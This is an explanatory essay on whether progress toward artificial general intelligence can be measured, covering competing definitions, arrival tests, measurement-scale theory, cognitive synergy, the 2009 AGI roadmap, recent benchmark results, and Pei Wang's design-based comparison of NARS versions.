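# Can progress toward artificial general intelligence be measured, and does the answer depend on how it is built?

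## What would it mean to measure progress toward AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to an artificial system with roughly the breadth of human cognitive ability, whereas narrow AI does one kind of thing. The usual example of narrow AI is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) point out in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* that Deep Blue could not readily apply its skill to other problems without substantial reprogramming. Human-like general intelligence was the aim of the whole field in the 1950s, and it is now the stated aim of companies such as OpenAI. Researchers have long argued about whether AGI is possible and when it might arrive. They also disagree about whether anyone can tell how far a given system has come toward it.

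### Definitions of AGI

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel popularised it in the following decade as the title of an edited book and then of a conference series. In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) grants that no precise definition has broad acceptance, and compares the situation to biology, where researchers study viruses and build synthetic organisms without a crisp definition of life. The comparison is more reassuring for people who want to build AGI than for people who want to measure it, because the definition determines what to measure.

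Several definitions of AGI are in current use. For their AGI score, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define it as a system that matches a well-educated adult across the range of cognitive abilities. Another definition starts from the researcher François Chollet's view of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, so an AGI would learn any skill about as efficiently as a human does. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work."

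A system might answer questions in medicine, law and chemistry as well as a graduate but be unable to learn an unfamiliar card game from a few rounds of play. It would have made a lot of progress toward AGI under the educated-adult definition, but perhaps almost none under the skill-acquisition definition. Under OpenAI's definition, the card game is irrelevant, and progress depends on how much paid work the system can take over.

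The AI researcher Pei Wang attributes such differences to which aspects of human intelligence people try to reproduce. His online introduction, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, still updated), lists projects that aim to reproduce the brain's structure, human behaviour, practical problem-solving, a set of cognitive functions, or a general principle of rationality. The best way to pursue one of these aims is usually a poor way to pursue the others, so progress on one may not be progress on another. The meaning of "general" is just as unclear. Wang and Goertzel (2007) used it to describe a system with the potential to solve any problem given proper experience, rather than one able to solve every problem. A test of present skill could miss that potential.

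### Tests of arrival and measures of partial progress

Most of the famous tests for AGI are pass-or-fail, and people agree to call a system AGI if it passes. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists four of these tests in apparent order of difficulty.

In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. In one strict version, based on the expected rules for a prize that Hugh Loebner offered, the program must fool half the judges over thirty minutes and also interpret sound and pictures. The coffee test comes from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's remark that no robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. A participant in a 2009 workshop at the University of Tennessee turned the remark into a procedure, which appears in Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*.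 The robot knocks, explains itself to a householder who has no connection with its makers, finds the kitchen and supplies, makes coffee to the householder's taste and serves it in another room. It may ask questions but may not receive physical help. The case for this as a test of generality is partly economic. Anyone who only wanted coffee would build a coffee machine into the robot, so, the argument goes, the only economical way to pass is to build a robot that can learn household chores in general.

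Goertzel's robot college student has to enrol at a university, take classes as human students do, and earn a degree. Nils Nilsson, an early leader of the AI field, proposed the last test, the employment test, which requires machines to be able to do the jobs that people do for pay.

People disagree about which of these tests is best, but it is clear what passing would look like. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2014), a survey of the field, concluded that metrics for the achievement of human-level AGI may be relatively straightforward, while metrics for partial progress remained "more controversial and problematic." A failed test for human-level AGI gives little indication of how close the system came. A robot that finds the kitchen but drops the cup fails, and so does one that never gets past the front door. An examiner could award marks for each stage, but would then have to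 decide how much each stage is worth.

In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) ask what it would mean for a system to be 25, 50 or 75 percent of the way there. Unlike MIRI, they classify the coffee test as a practical test of incremental progress. They note that some researchers think a task like this captures the core of general intelligence, while others expect a narrow program built for the purpose to pass it, in which case passing would show little about progress toward AGI.

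Nilsson's test is unusual because it comes with a partial scale. In the 2005 passage that Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reproduces, Nilsson proposes to measure progress by the fraction of jobs that machines can acceptably perform, and gives a sample list of 22, including paralegal, dishwasher, geographer, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. The fraction is a usable number, but it may not measure the distance to AGI. A single advance in language processing might enable machines to do the jobs of paralegal, proofreader and receptionist, while the roofer's helper's job could remain out of reach for decades because it requires better robotic hands. Splitting one job title into three would also change the fraction without any change in the machines.

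Adams and colleagues, who drew up a roadmap after the Tennessee workshop, thought a comprehensive, fine-grained measurement system was "practically impossible" because human general intelligence is so varied, so they settled for a set of milestones.

### From a partial order to a scale

A measurement needs a defined property, a way to compare things by that property, and a rule for turning the comparisons into numbers. The last step can mislead because numbers have an order, differences and ratios, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* stresses that these do not always correspond to anything in the objects. For example, an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C, even though 60 is twice 30.

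A ≽ B means that system A is at least as capable as system B. A scale of capability is a function f that gives each system a number so that f(A) ≥ f(B) exactly when A ≽ B. Such a function exists only if the comparison is transitive (if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C) and complete (any two systems can be compared). Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that AI systems meet these conditions, since one system may excel where another lags.

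Suppose three systems take a mathematics test and a planning test:

| System | Mathematics | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 |
| B | 60 | 60 |
| C | 50 | 30 |

A and B both beat C on every test, but each beats the other once, so neither ranks above the other. This is a partial order, in which only some pairs can be ranked. An examiner can force a ranking by averaging the scores, which puts A ahead by 65 to 60. But if planning counts twice, B leads by 60 to about 57, even though the systems haven't changed. Goertzel also pointed out, in the discussion under his post with Wigmore, that different systems come out on top depending on how the examiner weights the tests.

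A complete ranking gives what the psychologist S. S. Stevens called an ordinal scale. The standard example is the Mohs scale, which orders minerals by hardness from 1 to 10, but the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 8 to 9. The levels of AGI that Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023 are also ordinal: "Emerging", "Competent", "Expert", "Virtuoso" and "Superhuman". They rank systems but don't measure the distance between levels, so "Competent" could be close to "Emerging" in ability or close to "Superhuman".

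According to Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the distances on a scale carry no information if the scale still serves its purpose after someone squares all its values. A claim that a system is 57% of the way to AGI places it at 0.57 on a scale from 0 (the start) to 1 (the goal). Squaring the values leaves 0 and 1 unchanged and keeps every system in the same order, but 0.57 becomes about 0.32. If the evidence supports only the order, "57% of the way" and "32% of the way" describe the same system equally well.

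What the percentage needs is an interval scale, on which equal steps stand for equal amounts of the property. Temperature has one. Water that has warmed 57% of the way from freezing to boiling stands at 57 °C or 134.6 °F, and the fraction of the distance,

(current value − start) / (goal − start),

is 0.57 in either unit. A true zero is not necessary for this; it matters for claims such as "twice as intelligent", which require a ratio scale. But there must be an agreed start, an agreed goal, and some reason to think the steps between them are equal.

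The start and the goal may be easier to define than equal steps between them. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) argues that many scales rest on consensus about familiar reference points, like freezing and boiling water, and that researchers could anchor scales of cognitive ability in human performance in the same way. Stevens notes that people marked off equal steps of temperature by equal volumes of expansion in a liquid. AI test scores have no obvious equivalent, so it is unclear whether a rise from 40 to 50 is the same amount of progress as a rise from 80 to 90.

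*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) goes further and aims for ratio scales of task demand, where zero means no demand. But its graders assign whole levels from 0 to 5, and it appeals to the common practice of treating ordinal scales with at least five levels as interval or ratio scales. That practice does not make the steps between levels equal. Stevens tolerated similar shortcuts. He noted that psychologists mostly use ordinal scales and average the scores anyway, often with fruitful results, and that the error depends on how unequal the steps are. A percentage of the way to AGI could similarly be useful as a rough index, though nobody knows how distorted it would be.

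### Construct validity

AI already has ratio scales, which have a true zero and meaningful ratios. Perrier lists training time, energy use and the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a neural network. But these measure how much went into a system or how large it is, so any claim about its intelligence requires a further inference.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed the concept for attributes, such as intelligence, that have no single outward criterion. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which summarises this history, adds that validity applies to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. So the same bar exam could be a valid measure of a law graduate's competence and a poor measure of a language model's. A test can go wrong by leaving out part of the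 property. For example, a test of general intelligence would do this if it never required the system to learn anything. A test can also reward something else, such as having seen the answers in training.

Chess shows how success at one task can mislead as a measure of progress toward AGI. MIRI quotes Allen Newell and colleagues, who wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. They added that a machine might instead succeed through some trick, as a wheel does the work of a leg without resembling one. Deep Blue did succeed that way, using a method quite unlike human thought.

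Human exams carry a similar risk. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, notes that their designers assume every test-taker has the basic features of human intelligence. People who are good at verbal analogies tend to have many other useful abilities, which is why analogy questions are informative. Goertzel observed in 2011 that the programs then able to solve such questions reasonably well had no other useful abilities. Today's models have far broader abilities, so that example is dated, but we still need to check, for each kind of machine, whether having one ability implies having others.

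One common way to check a test is to compare its scores with an outside criterion, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) calls criterion validity. This is hard to do for AGI because there is no agreed example of one to compare with. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports an argument that researchers should systematically work out the concept they want to measure before they design a test for it. If so, a measure of progress toward AGI depends on a theory of what general intelligence consists of, and researchers who build different kinds of system tend to hold different theories.

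### Four families of design

An architecture is a system's overall plan: its parts, how they interact and how the system learns. It is usually based on a design principle, an idea of what makes a system intelligent. Goertzel's 2014 survey sorts architectures into symbolic, emergentist, hybrid and universalist families, and his 2023 paper explains these families in more detail.

Symbolic designs are based on the idea that minds exist mainly to manipulate symbols representing the world or themselves. Cyc, a long-running symbolic project, set out to write down common sense as facts and rules in a formal language. Emergentist researchers expect reasoning and all other mental abilities to arise from simpler underlying processes, often networks of artificial neurons. Hybrid designs combine the two approaches. OpenCog, a framework Goertzel helped design, runs symbolic, neural and evolutionary methods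 on one shared store of knowledge. Universalist researchers start with a mathematical ideal, such as Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which would be extremely intelligent given unlimited computing power, and look for versions that could actually run.

Large language models, the neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT, are broadly emergentist. Goertzel notes, however, that engineers carefully design the architecture and only the patterns inside it emerge. He also says GPT-4 became partly hybrid once it could use a symbolic tool such as the mathematics program Wolfram Alpha. By that reasoning, a 2026 model working inside a harness, the software that gives it memory, tools and a way to act, is more hybrid than the network alone.

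Progress looks different for each family of approaches. The Cyc team expected to need at least a million facts, so it could measure progress by counting them. Someone who thinks intelligence emerges from training a large network will look for a fall in the network's error. Even the order of milestones depends on the design. Adams and colleagues declined to rank their list of human competencies because some groups start with perception and movement, while logic-based groups start with language and inference, and any fixed order would have favoured one side.

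### Measuring by design or by tasks

This leaves two broad ways to measure partial progress. The first is to measure by design. A research group states its design principle, derives from it the parts or quantities that an AGI must have, and tracks how much of that is in place. The resulting measures are architecture-specific, so there is no obvious way to compare the number of facts in Cyc with a language model's training error. Such measures can show progress before a system does anything impressive, but they are only as good as the principle behind them. If common sense is not a stock of facts, a system with a million facts may be no closer to AGI than one with a thousand.

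The second answer is to give every system the same broad set of tasks and ignore how it works inside. In the email discussion that followed Goertzel and Wigmore's post, Russell Wallace argued that AGI is by definition about performing well at many different things, so a single test is of little use and only a combination of many tests could track progress. The DeepMind levels take the same approach, explicitly focusing on what a system can do rather than how it does it. An architecture-neutral measure like this doesn't require a theory of how the system works, but it does require a theory of which tasks to include and how much each should count. The DeepMind proposal did not specify which tasks to use or how many a system must handle to count as general.

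## Why might a system that is most of the way to AGI score badly on every test?

Giving every system the same tasks measures progress only if a system halfway to AGI generally scores higher than one a quarter of the way there. In their 2011 blog post, Goertzel and Wigmore suggested that this may not hold, because an incomplete AGI might do worse than a much simpler program at any task an examiner sets. If so, partial progress is hard to measure because of the nature of general intelligence, and better tests may not help. They considered this explanation plausible but had not proved it.

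### Gaming a test with a narrow program

Besides the coffee test, Goertzel and Wigmore considered tasks such as answering questions about a story, passing the elementary-school reading curriculum and learning an arbitrary video game from experience. They thought that passing such a test could show progress toward AGI, but only under some assumptions about how the system passes. Suppose one robot makes coffee using general methods that would also let it learn to do laundry, and another follows a long list of coffee routines programmed by engineers. If their coffee is equally good, an examiner who judges only the coffee will give both robots the same mark.

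Researchers disagreed about which of these tests a purpose-built program could pass, and the only way to find out was for many people to try hard for a long time.

### Cognitive synergy

Goertzel and Wigmore base their explanation on complex systems, in which a small change to the underlying structure can transform the overall behaviour. They call a high-level property "tricky" if its existence depends sensitively on the system's low-level details. They hypothesise that general intelligence is tricky when computing power is limited.

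The main proposed reason is cognitive synergy, which means that human-level AGI depends on several components working together. In OpenCog, for example, these include multiple memory systems, each with its own way of learning. Suppose an AGI needs ten components. A system with eight might be severely impaired, and one with six or seven might be able to do hardly anything. This example is probably simpler than reality. Different routes to AGI might need different components, and the same pattern might appear in a system that has no distinct components, only quantities that vary continuously.

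Synergy would explain why an incomplete AGI performs poorly, but not why something simpler would beat it. To explain that, Goertzel and Wigmore propose a stronger hypothesis, tricky cognitive synergy, which holds that for any given task, some system much simpler than six of the ten components does the task better than those six. They thought this plausible because a component of an AGI has to interact with many other components as well as handle its own problems, which probably makes it more complicated and harder to build. This matched their experience with OpenCog, where fitting an AI process tightly into the system tended to take more work than preparing a similar process to run alone.

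### An illustration with ten parts

The following numbers are an illustration, not data. Suppose that a complete AGI has ten parts and scores 1 on every task, and that each missing part multiplies its score by 0.3. With k parts in place, the score is

0.3^(10 − k).

A narrow program written for the task scores 0.4. For comparison, the last column of the table shows a system in which each part independently contributes a tenth.

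| Parts in place | Score if the parts depend on one another | Score if each part adds a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.0081 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 0.027 | 0.7 |
| 8 | 0.09 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |

With eight of its ten interdependent parts in place, the system is 80% complete by count but scores less than a quarter as high as the narrow program. With nine parts, it still scores lower. A funder who went by scores would back the narrow program until the tenth part was in place.

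The scores still contain information, because each added part multiplies them by the same factor. Someone who knew the factor could work out from a score of 0.09 that two parts were missing. But on a test of 100 questions, the six-part system would get about one right and the seven-part system about three, and luck could easily hide that difference. A score of 0.4 also doesn't show that it came from a narrow program. To read a score as a distance from AGI, the examiner needs to know what kind of system produced it and which parts that system needs, but an architecture-neutral test is supposed to work without that kind of theory.

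### The exchange under the post

Russell Wallace proposed a compound test made up of many different tasks. Goertzel objected that it would be hard to decide how to weight the tasks. Replying to an anonymous commenter, he added that if scores on narrow tasks were averaged, a collection of specialised programs would match or beat an AGI until the AGI was rather advanced. In the illustration, a hundred narrow programs that each score 0.4 on their own task average 0.4, while the eight-part system still averages 0.09.

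Richard Loosemore, another AGI researcher, sympathized with the argument and restated it in terms of the mapping from mechanisms to behaviour. If this mapping is smooth, a small improvement in behaviour takes only a small change in the mechanism. Loosemore expected it to be badly uneven in places. A slightly better system might then have a very different design, and a team tuning its existing design would get stuck without knowing why. He proposed staying close to the design of the human mind because he thought evolution had already found a relatively smooth region by trial and error. Goertzel agreed that the trickiness extends inside individual components, but was more optimistic that careful analysis could find designs that work.

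Loosemore also wanted each system to come with a developmental history. A robot that made coffee would interest him only if it could also show how it had learned the skills that led up to making coffee. Goertzel thought this was sensible but open to cheating. A developer could program in the finished skill, have the system reveal it step by step, and defend this as a model of how children's brains develop.

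Tom Michael, a commenter who worked in neuropsychological assessment, described a similar problem with brain-injured patients. Psychologists can reliably measure that a patient has trouble planning, but planning draws on several processes, and it is very hard to tell which of them the injury has damaged. Simpler tasks would help isolate a single process, but Michael pointed out that these are also the tasks narrow AI is most likely to solve.

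Goertzel thought the most promising approach was to give systems a wide variety of unannounced tasks and watch them learn. If tricky cognitive synergy holds, then for each task there is a simpler program that beats the incomplete AGI, but not necessarily one that beats it at every task. Unannounced tasks avoid much of this difficulty because developers can't assemble the right hundred programs without knowing the hundred tasks.

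Ordinary synergy alone could still make an incomplete AGI fail such a test. Goertzel predicted that most AGI programs would do very badly until they reached a critical level of completeness, then make a large jump, and then progress steadily. He called that critical level the "AGI Sputnik Moment".

### The 2009 roadmap

Goertzel had already worked on the problem with a larger group, as a co-author of the roadmap that Adams and colleagues drew up after the Tennessee workshop. A technology roadmap usually leads from a known starting point to an agreed result, but the workshop had neither. The group chose human development from birth to adulthood as the overall path. They drew a map with Jean Piaget's stages of individual mental development on one axis and Lev Vygotsky's account of social and cultural learning on the other, and placed seven scenarios on it as milestones.

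Each scenario combines an environment with a set of tasks. In one, a system has to learn video games that its developers have never seen. Others take place in a preschool, a high-school classroom or a stranger's kitchen. The most demanding is Nilsson's employment test. Each scenario's tasks have to cover 14 areas of competence, such as memory, planning and social interaction. In one preschool task, Sam watches Ben put a ball in a red box. Ben moves it to a blue box while Sam is out of the room, and the system has to say where Sam thinks the ball is.

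Adams and colleagues knew that a long list of tasks encourages what they call the "big switch statement" approach, in which a simple mechanism picks the right specialised program for each task. Their main defence was to keep the tasks fairly broad and the environments unpredictable, for instance by using an arbitrary preschool instead of one that developers could prepare for. They also pointed out that many of the competencies involve learning, so even a system built this way would contain programs that could learn a great deal.

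The classroom scenario also suggests a way to test a system that lacks some of its parts. Hidden staff may handle speech recognition and interpret the scene while researchers examine how the system learns and deals with other students. Adams and colleagues wanted such stand-ins so that groups could work on different problems at the same time, but they might also reveal progress that synergy hides. In the ten-part illustration, an eight-part system with good substitutes for the missing two might score close to 1 instead of 0.09. But the examiner would have to know which parts were missing and make sure that the human helpers weren't doing the thinking.

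The roadmap includes a rough guide to partial progress. If a system did well in several scenarios on tasks from 25% of the competency areas, its creators could claim interesting progress. At 50% the progress would be very substantial, and at 90% they would have almost reached AGI. Adams and colleagues call this a qualitative assessment, not a precise measure.

This guide is hard to reconcile with cognitive synergy. If most abilities appear only once the last components are in place, a system could be close to AGI and show competence in almost none of the 14 areas. The two ideas are compatible if competence in many areas is evidence of progress, but competence in only a few is weak evidence either way. Even competence in many areas might be misleading. The roadmap repeats a warning from the researchers John Laird and Robert Wray that an architecture that meets some of the requirements for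 AGI may be impossible to extend to the rest.

### Whether the argument can be wrong

Goertzel and Wigmore concluded that AGI developers shouldn't worry too much about producing compelling intermediate results. Two-thirds of a human brain may not be much use, and the same may be true of two-thirds of an AGI. This conclusion is convenient for a project with little to show, and they seem to have realised that. They insisted that they would love a rigorous test, not least to convince sceptics and funders.

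The argument that a system most of the way to AGI could score badly on every test makes test results very hard to learn from. If nine in ten promising designs score badly while they are incomplete, and so do nine in ten hopeless ones, a bad score doesn't change the odds that a design is promising. Good results don't help much either, because a high score at an early stage might just mean that someone has built a narrow program. A group that has installed every component it planned and seen no jump in performance can always conclude that another component is missing.

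The idea would be testable if a group listed the necessary components in advance and predicted how performance should change as it added each one. In the illustration, the score should more than triple each time. But Goertzel and Wigmore acknowledged that no AGI theorist had proposed a list of crisply defined components that are necessary and sufficient for AGI. Without one, it is unclear what "two-thirds of an AGI" means, and a claim to be most of the way there has as little support as a claim to be nowhere near it.

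Brain injuries offer mixed evidence about what happens when a general intelligence loses a part. Michael's patients fit the synergy hypothesis fairly well, since damage in any of several places can disrupt planning. But people who lose the ability to understand or produce words can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music, as Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026). Under a strict ten-part model, the damage would be much wider. Human intelligence may depend on synergy for some abilities and much less for others.

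### What language models show

Language models are probably the best evidence that the argument doesn't hold for every route to AGI. They have improved at many things at once, and they were useful long before anyone thought they were close to AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) gave GPT-5 an AGI score about twice as high as GPT-4's, based on a broad range of human cognitive abilities. In *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, reviewed progress on tasks where answers are hard to check. He found rapid improvement almost everywhere, including in philosophical reasoning, although research taste and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

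A pocket calculator is still more reliable at arithmetic than a language model working without tools, and a chess engine is better at chess. For many tasks, some simpler system may do better. This was expected to make a partly general system look unimpressive, but at least for language models, it hasn't.

One likely reason is that engineers don't build a language model by adding ten interdependent faculties one at a time. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that a model's linguistic and reasoning abilities aren't cleanly separated. Training adjusts the same network for both. This weakens the synergy hypothesis but doesn't rule it out, since Goertzel and Wigmore allowed for a version without distinct components. Under that version, though, we would still expect a long period of poor performance before a steep rise, and the broad gains of language models don't fit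 that pattern.

Steady improvement in language models doesn't show that other designs must also improve steadily. In Loosemore's terms, researchers who scale up language models may have found a smooth region of the mapping from mechanism to behaviour, but that is little evidence of how smooth the mapping is around OpenCog. An OpenCog-style AGI that is eight-tenths complete might still be nearly useless. Steady improvement also doesn't show that language models will reach AGI. If they lack something essential, their scores could keep rising for years and then level off short of AGI.

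*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) takes interdependence into account when combining scores, by replacing the plain average with stricter formulas that penalise unevenness. If a system scores 0.9 on one ability and 0.1 on another, the plain average is 0.5, the geometric mean (here, the square root of their product) is 0.3, and the harmonic mean is 0.18. Current models score far lower under the stricter formulas. This shows that their abilities are uneven, but not that the abilities depend on one another, because that dependence is an assumption behind the formulas. In the ten-part illustration, by contrast, a missing part lowers performance on every task before anyone calculates an average.

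### The predicted jump and Goertzel's later views

In 2026, scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test that resembles the roadmap's video-game scenario, jumped roughly as Goertzel had predicted. The test places a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. The system has to explore, work out how the environment behaves, identify a goal and plan how to reach it, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the spring, Chollet said that even the top models scored below 1% and that any rapid improvement would be real progress toward AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% using the standard harness and 99.9% using one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

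The sudden rise fits Goertzel's prediction, but other facts fit it less well. The models that scored below 1% were already doing well on many other tests. The gap between Astra's two scores shows that the harness can change the score a lot even when the model stays the same. The test's format had also been public for months, so developers had time to prepare for that kind of puzzle even if they hadn't seen the particular games. Goertzel's prediction was about a varied set of unannounced tasks.

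Goertzel doesn't seem to regard Astra as the breakthrough. He told Musser that it did only what he could do on his own, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. In October 2024 he had titled a post in his newsletter, *Eurykosmotron*, "GPT o1 -- A Big Step, But Not Exactly Towards AGI". He evidently still thinks that a system can become much more capable without coming much closer to AGI.

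His comments on measurement have also been fairly consistent. In Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI* (2023), he welcomed a new Chinese test platform as a useful tool but rejected the idea of a single litmus test. General intelligence, he said, has many dimensions, and different unfinished systems will do well on different ones. Temperature and pressure, by contrast, have precise definitions and can be measured accurately with the right instrument.

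The AGI Society took a similar approach when technology executives said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived. Goertzel leads the society, according to Digital Disruption's *Godfather of AGI on Why Big Tech Innovation Is Over*. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) states that AGI has no generally accepted empirical test, and compares Astra's results with a long list of proposed tests, from Turing's onwards. The computer scientist Toby Walsh made much the same point as Wallace had in 2011, telling Information Age that the "G" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026).

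The AGI Society also warned against crediting one system with the achievements of several. OpenAI had just announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model generated the proposed proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. Counting the proof as evidence of Astra's generality would repeat the mistake that Adams and colleagues feared with the big switch statement, which is giving a collection of systems the credit due to a single general one.

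## Is progress easier to measure when the design principle is explicit?

In the ten-part illustration, an examiner could read a low score as a distance from AGI only if they had a theory of which parts the system needs. Pei Wang similarly thinks that people can't measure intelligence in general until they have defined it.

The fullest statement of this view is Wang's *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The argument has four premises:

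1. Comparing or measuring a property requires a definition of it.
2. A design principle supplies a definition for the systems built on it.
3. Researchers can then compare versions of such a system by analysing their designs as well as by testing them.
4. Systems built on different principles share no such definition, so nobody can say which of them is more intelligent.

The need for a definition is the easiest premise to accept, but a shared definition is hard to find. *What is Meant by AGI?* (Xu, 2024) defines the common core as adaptation to open environments, with limited resources, according to certain principles. It leaves the principles open because researchers disagree about them. But a developer would need those principles to check a design, so agreement on the rest of the definition wouldn't provide much of a measure. In the 2026 version of his online introduction, Wang concludes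 that without a consensus on how to measure AGI, claims that someone has achieved it are "only personal opinions."

An explicit design principle lets researchers analyze a system as well as test it. In *The Evaluation of AGI Systems* (2010), Wang recommended doing both, by comparing the system with human intelligence and working out what its model assumes and implies. Analysis might help with an incomplete AGI that scores badly on every test, because someone who knows what a new part is for might be able to tell whether it was an improvement.

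### Five conceptions of AI

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Wang describes both humans and machines as receiving inputs, passing through internal states and producing actions. His five conceptions of AI, which match the five research aims in his online introduction, differ in which of these must resemble a human's, and each implies its own measure.

| Conception | What has to resemble a human | What to measure | Main difficulty |
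|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Inputs, internal states and actions | Similarity to the brain | No agreement on which features of the brain matter |
| Behaviour | Inputs and actions | How hard it is to tell the system from a person | Human behaviour also depends on biology and culture |
| Capability | The solution to a particular problem | Performance on hard problems or benchmarks | No agreed set of problems that require intelligence |
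| Function | The way a type of problem leads to a solution | A checklist of functions such as planning and learning | No agreed list, and the functions may not fit together |
| Principle | The way a whole history of experience leads to behaviour | Agreement with a general principle of rationality | The principle may be wrong |

A system can improve on one of these measures while getting worse on another. Suppose engineers improve a chatbot until it answers every medical question correctly within a second. The chatbot is now more capable, but it is no better as a model of the brain, and it is a worse imitation of human behaviour because no doctor is that fast or reliable.

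The capability measure also has a moving target. Many people define AI as getting computers to solve problems that only human minds can solve. Once a computer solves one of these problems, it no longer qualifies, so the field can keep solving problems without getting closer to its goal.

Some researchers hope to combine the five approaches, like the blind men in the story who each touch a different part of an elephant. Wang instead compares the approaches to views of Mount Lu, which in a poem by Su Shi looks like a range from one direction and a cliff from another. Those views can't be added together to make the mountain. If Wang is right, adding up progress on all five measures wouldn't give total progress toward AGI.

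### How Wang compares versions of NARS

Wang's own project, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), belongs to the principle family. So does AIXI, which rests on a different principle and has its own mathematical measure, universal intelligence. Wang defines intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment when it has too little knowledge and too few resources for the problems it faces. Such a system has limited memory and processing power. New tasks can arrive at any moment, and a late answer may be worthless. People can ask it anything and tell it anything, even things that contradict its beliefs. By this definition, even a fast program for sorting lists isn't intelligent, because it has a complete procedure and enough time to carry it out.

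NARS stores its beliefs as statements in a formal language called Narsese, each with a truth-value that records how strongly the system's experience supports it. For example, after several observations of white swans, NARS could infer that swans are white. A black swan would weaken the support for that belief without making the system give it up. The inference rules include deduction, induction, analogy and abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to a possible explanation. NARS never has time to make every possible inference, so a control mechanism divides time and memory among its tasks by priority. If someone repeats a question, the system may give a different answer because its experience has changed.

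Wang compares the logic and the control mechanism separately. Other things being equal, a version of NARS is more intelligent if its language can express more, if it has more inference rules, or if it has more channels for input and output. Wang thinks developers can establish this by studying the design. A control mechanism is better if it uses time and memory more efficiently. Analysis can settle some choices about control too, but others need testing, for instance by comparing a system's answers at different moments or with different amounts of memory.

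Wang doesn't count improvements from training or education as progress, because these change what the system knows but not how it adapts. He also doesn't count a change that speeds up some tasks but hurts performance on others, because it gives the system a different "personality" but roughly the same intelligence.

Consider three imaginary versions of NARS that use time and memory equally well:

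| Version | What its language can express | Inference rules | Channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Relations between things | 12 | Text |
| B | Relations between things, and the order of events | A's 12 and 6 more | Text |
| C | Relations between things | A's 12 | Text and a camera |

B can do everything A can do and can also reason about time, so B is more intelligent than A. C is also more intelligent than A, because it can see. But the principle gives no way to weigh B's richer logic against C's vision, so neither ranks above the other. Wang accepts that his comparisons give only a partial order, since the better version may depend on the environment. For example, C might adapt better in a warehouse, while B might be better at planning deliveries.

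Even B's lead over A depends on the assumption that they use resources equally well. B's six extra rules give it more possible inferences to choose from at every step. If this made B half as fast, A would lead on efficiency and B on logic, and the principle would no longer rank them. Real design changes often improve one thing and worsen another, so analysis alone may fail to rank many pairs of real versions.

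Wang suggests that a system could still be given an "IQ", defined as the percentage of comparable systems that are less intelligent than it is. B beats one of the two other versions, so its IQ is 50. If someone builds four more versions, all worse than B, it beats five of the six others and its IQ rises to 83, although B hasn't changed. Wang acknowledges that the number would be valid only for a time, and he doubts it would be very useful at this stage.

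Neither the partial order nor the percentage measures how far a system is from AGI. Wang's course notes, *Scope and Boundary*, come closest to defining an endpoint, with a list of remaining work. It includes the top layers of the logic, which cover language, mathematics, sensorimotor skills and self-control, as well as testing, tuning and educating the system. The list shows what remains to be done, but not how much of the remaining work each item accounts for.

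### Skill and its rate of change

When developers do test NARS, the score reflects both what the system has learned and how well it learns. Wang separates the two. Assuming problem-solving can be scored in a reasonable way, he writes S(t) for a system's score at time t and S′(t) for its rate of change. He calls S(t) skill or expertise, and thinks S′(t) is closer to what people mean by intelligence.

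An ordinary program has constant skill, so its rate of change is zero. A typical machine-learning model improves during training and then levels off. Wang intends NARS to keep adapting at a roughly constant rate for as long as it runs. He also describes a hypothetical superintelligence whose skill and rate of change both increase over time, but he doesn't consider it realistic.

Suppose an examiner tests two systems over ten weeks. System X scores 80 every time. System Y starts at 20 and rises steadily to 60. The average rate of change is

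(S(10) − S(0)) / 10,

which is 0 points a week for X and 4 points a week for Y.

A static test compares the scores themselves and puts X ahead by 80 to 60 at the end. A dynamic test compares the rates of improvement and puts Y ahead. If Y kept improving at its current rate, it would catch up with X in week 15. But Y might level off at 65, and ten weeks of scores can't rule that out. X is still the better choice for someone who needs the work done in week ten.

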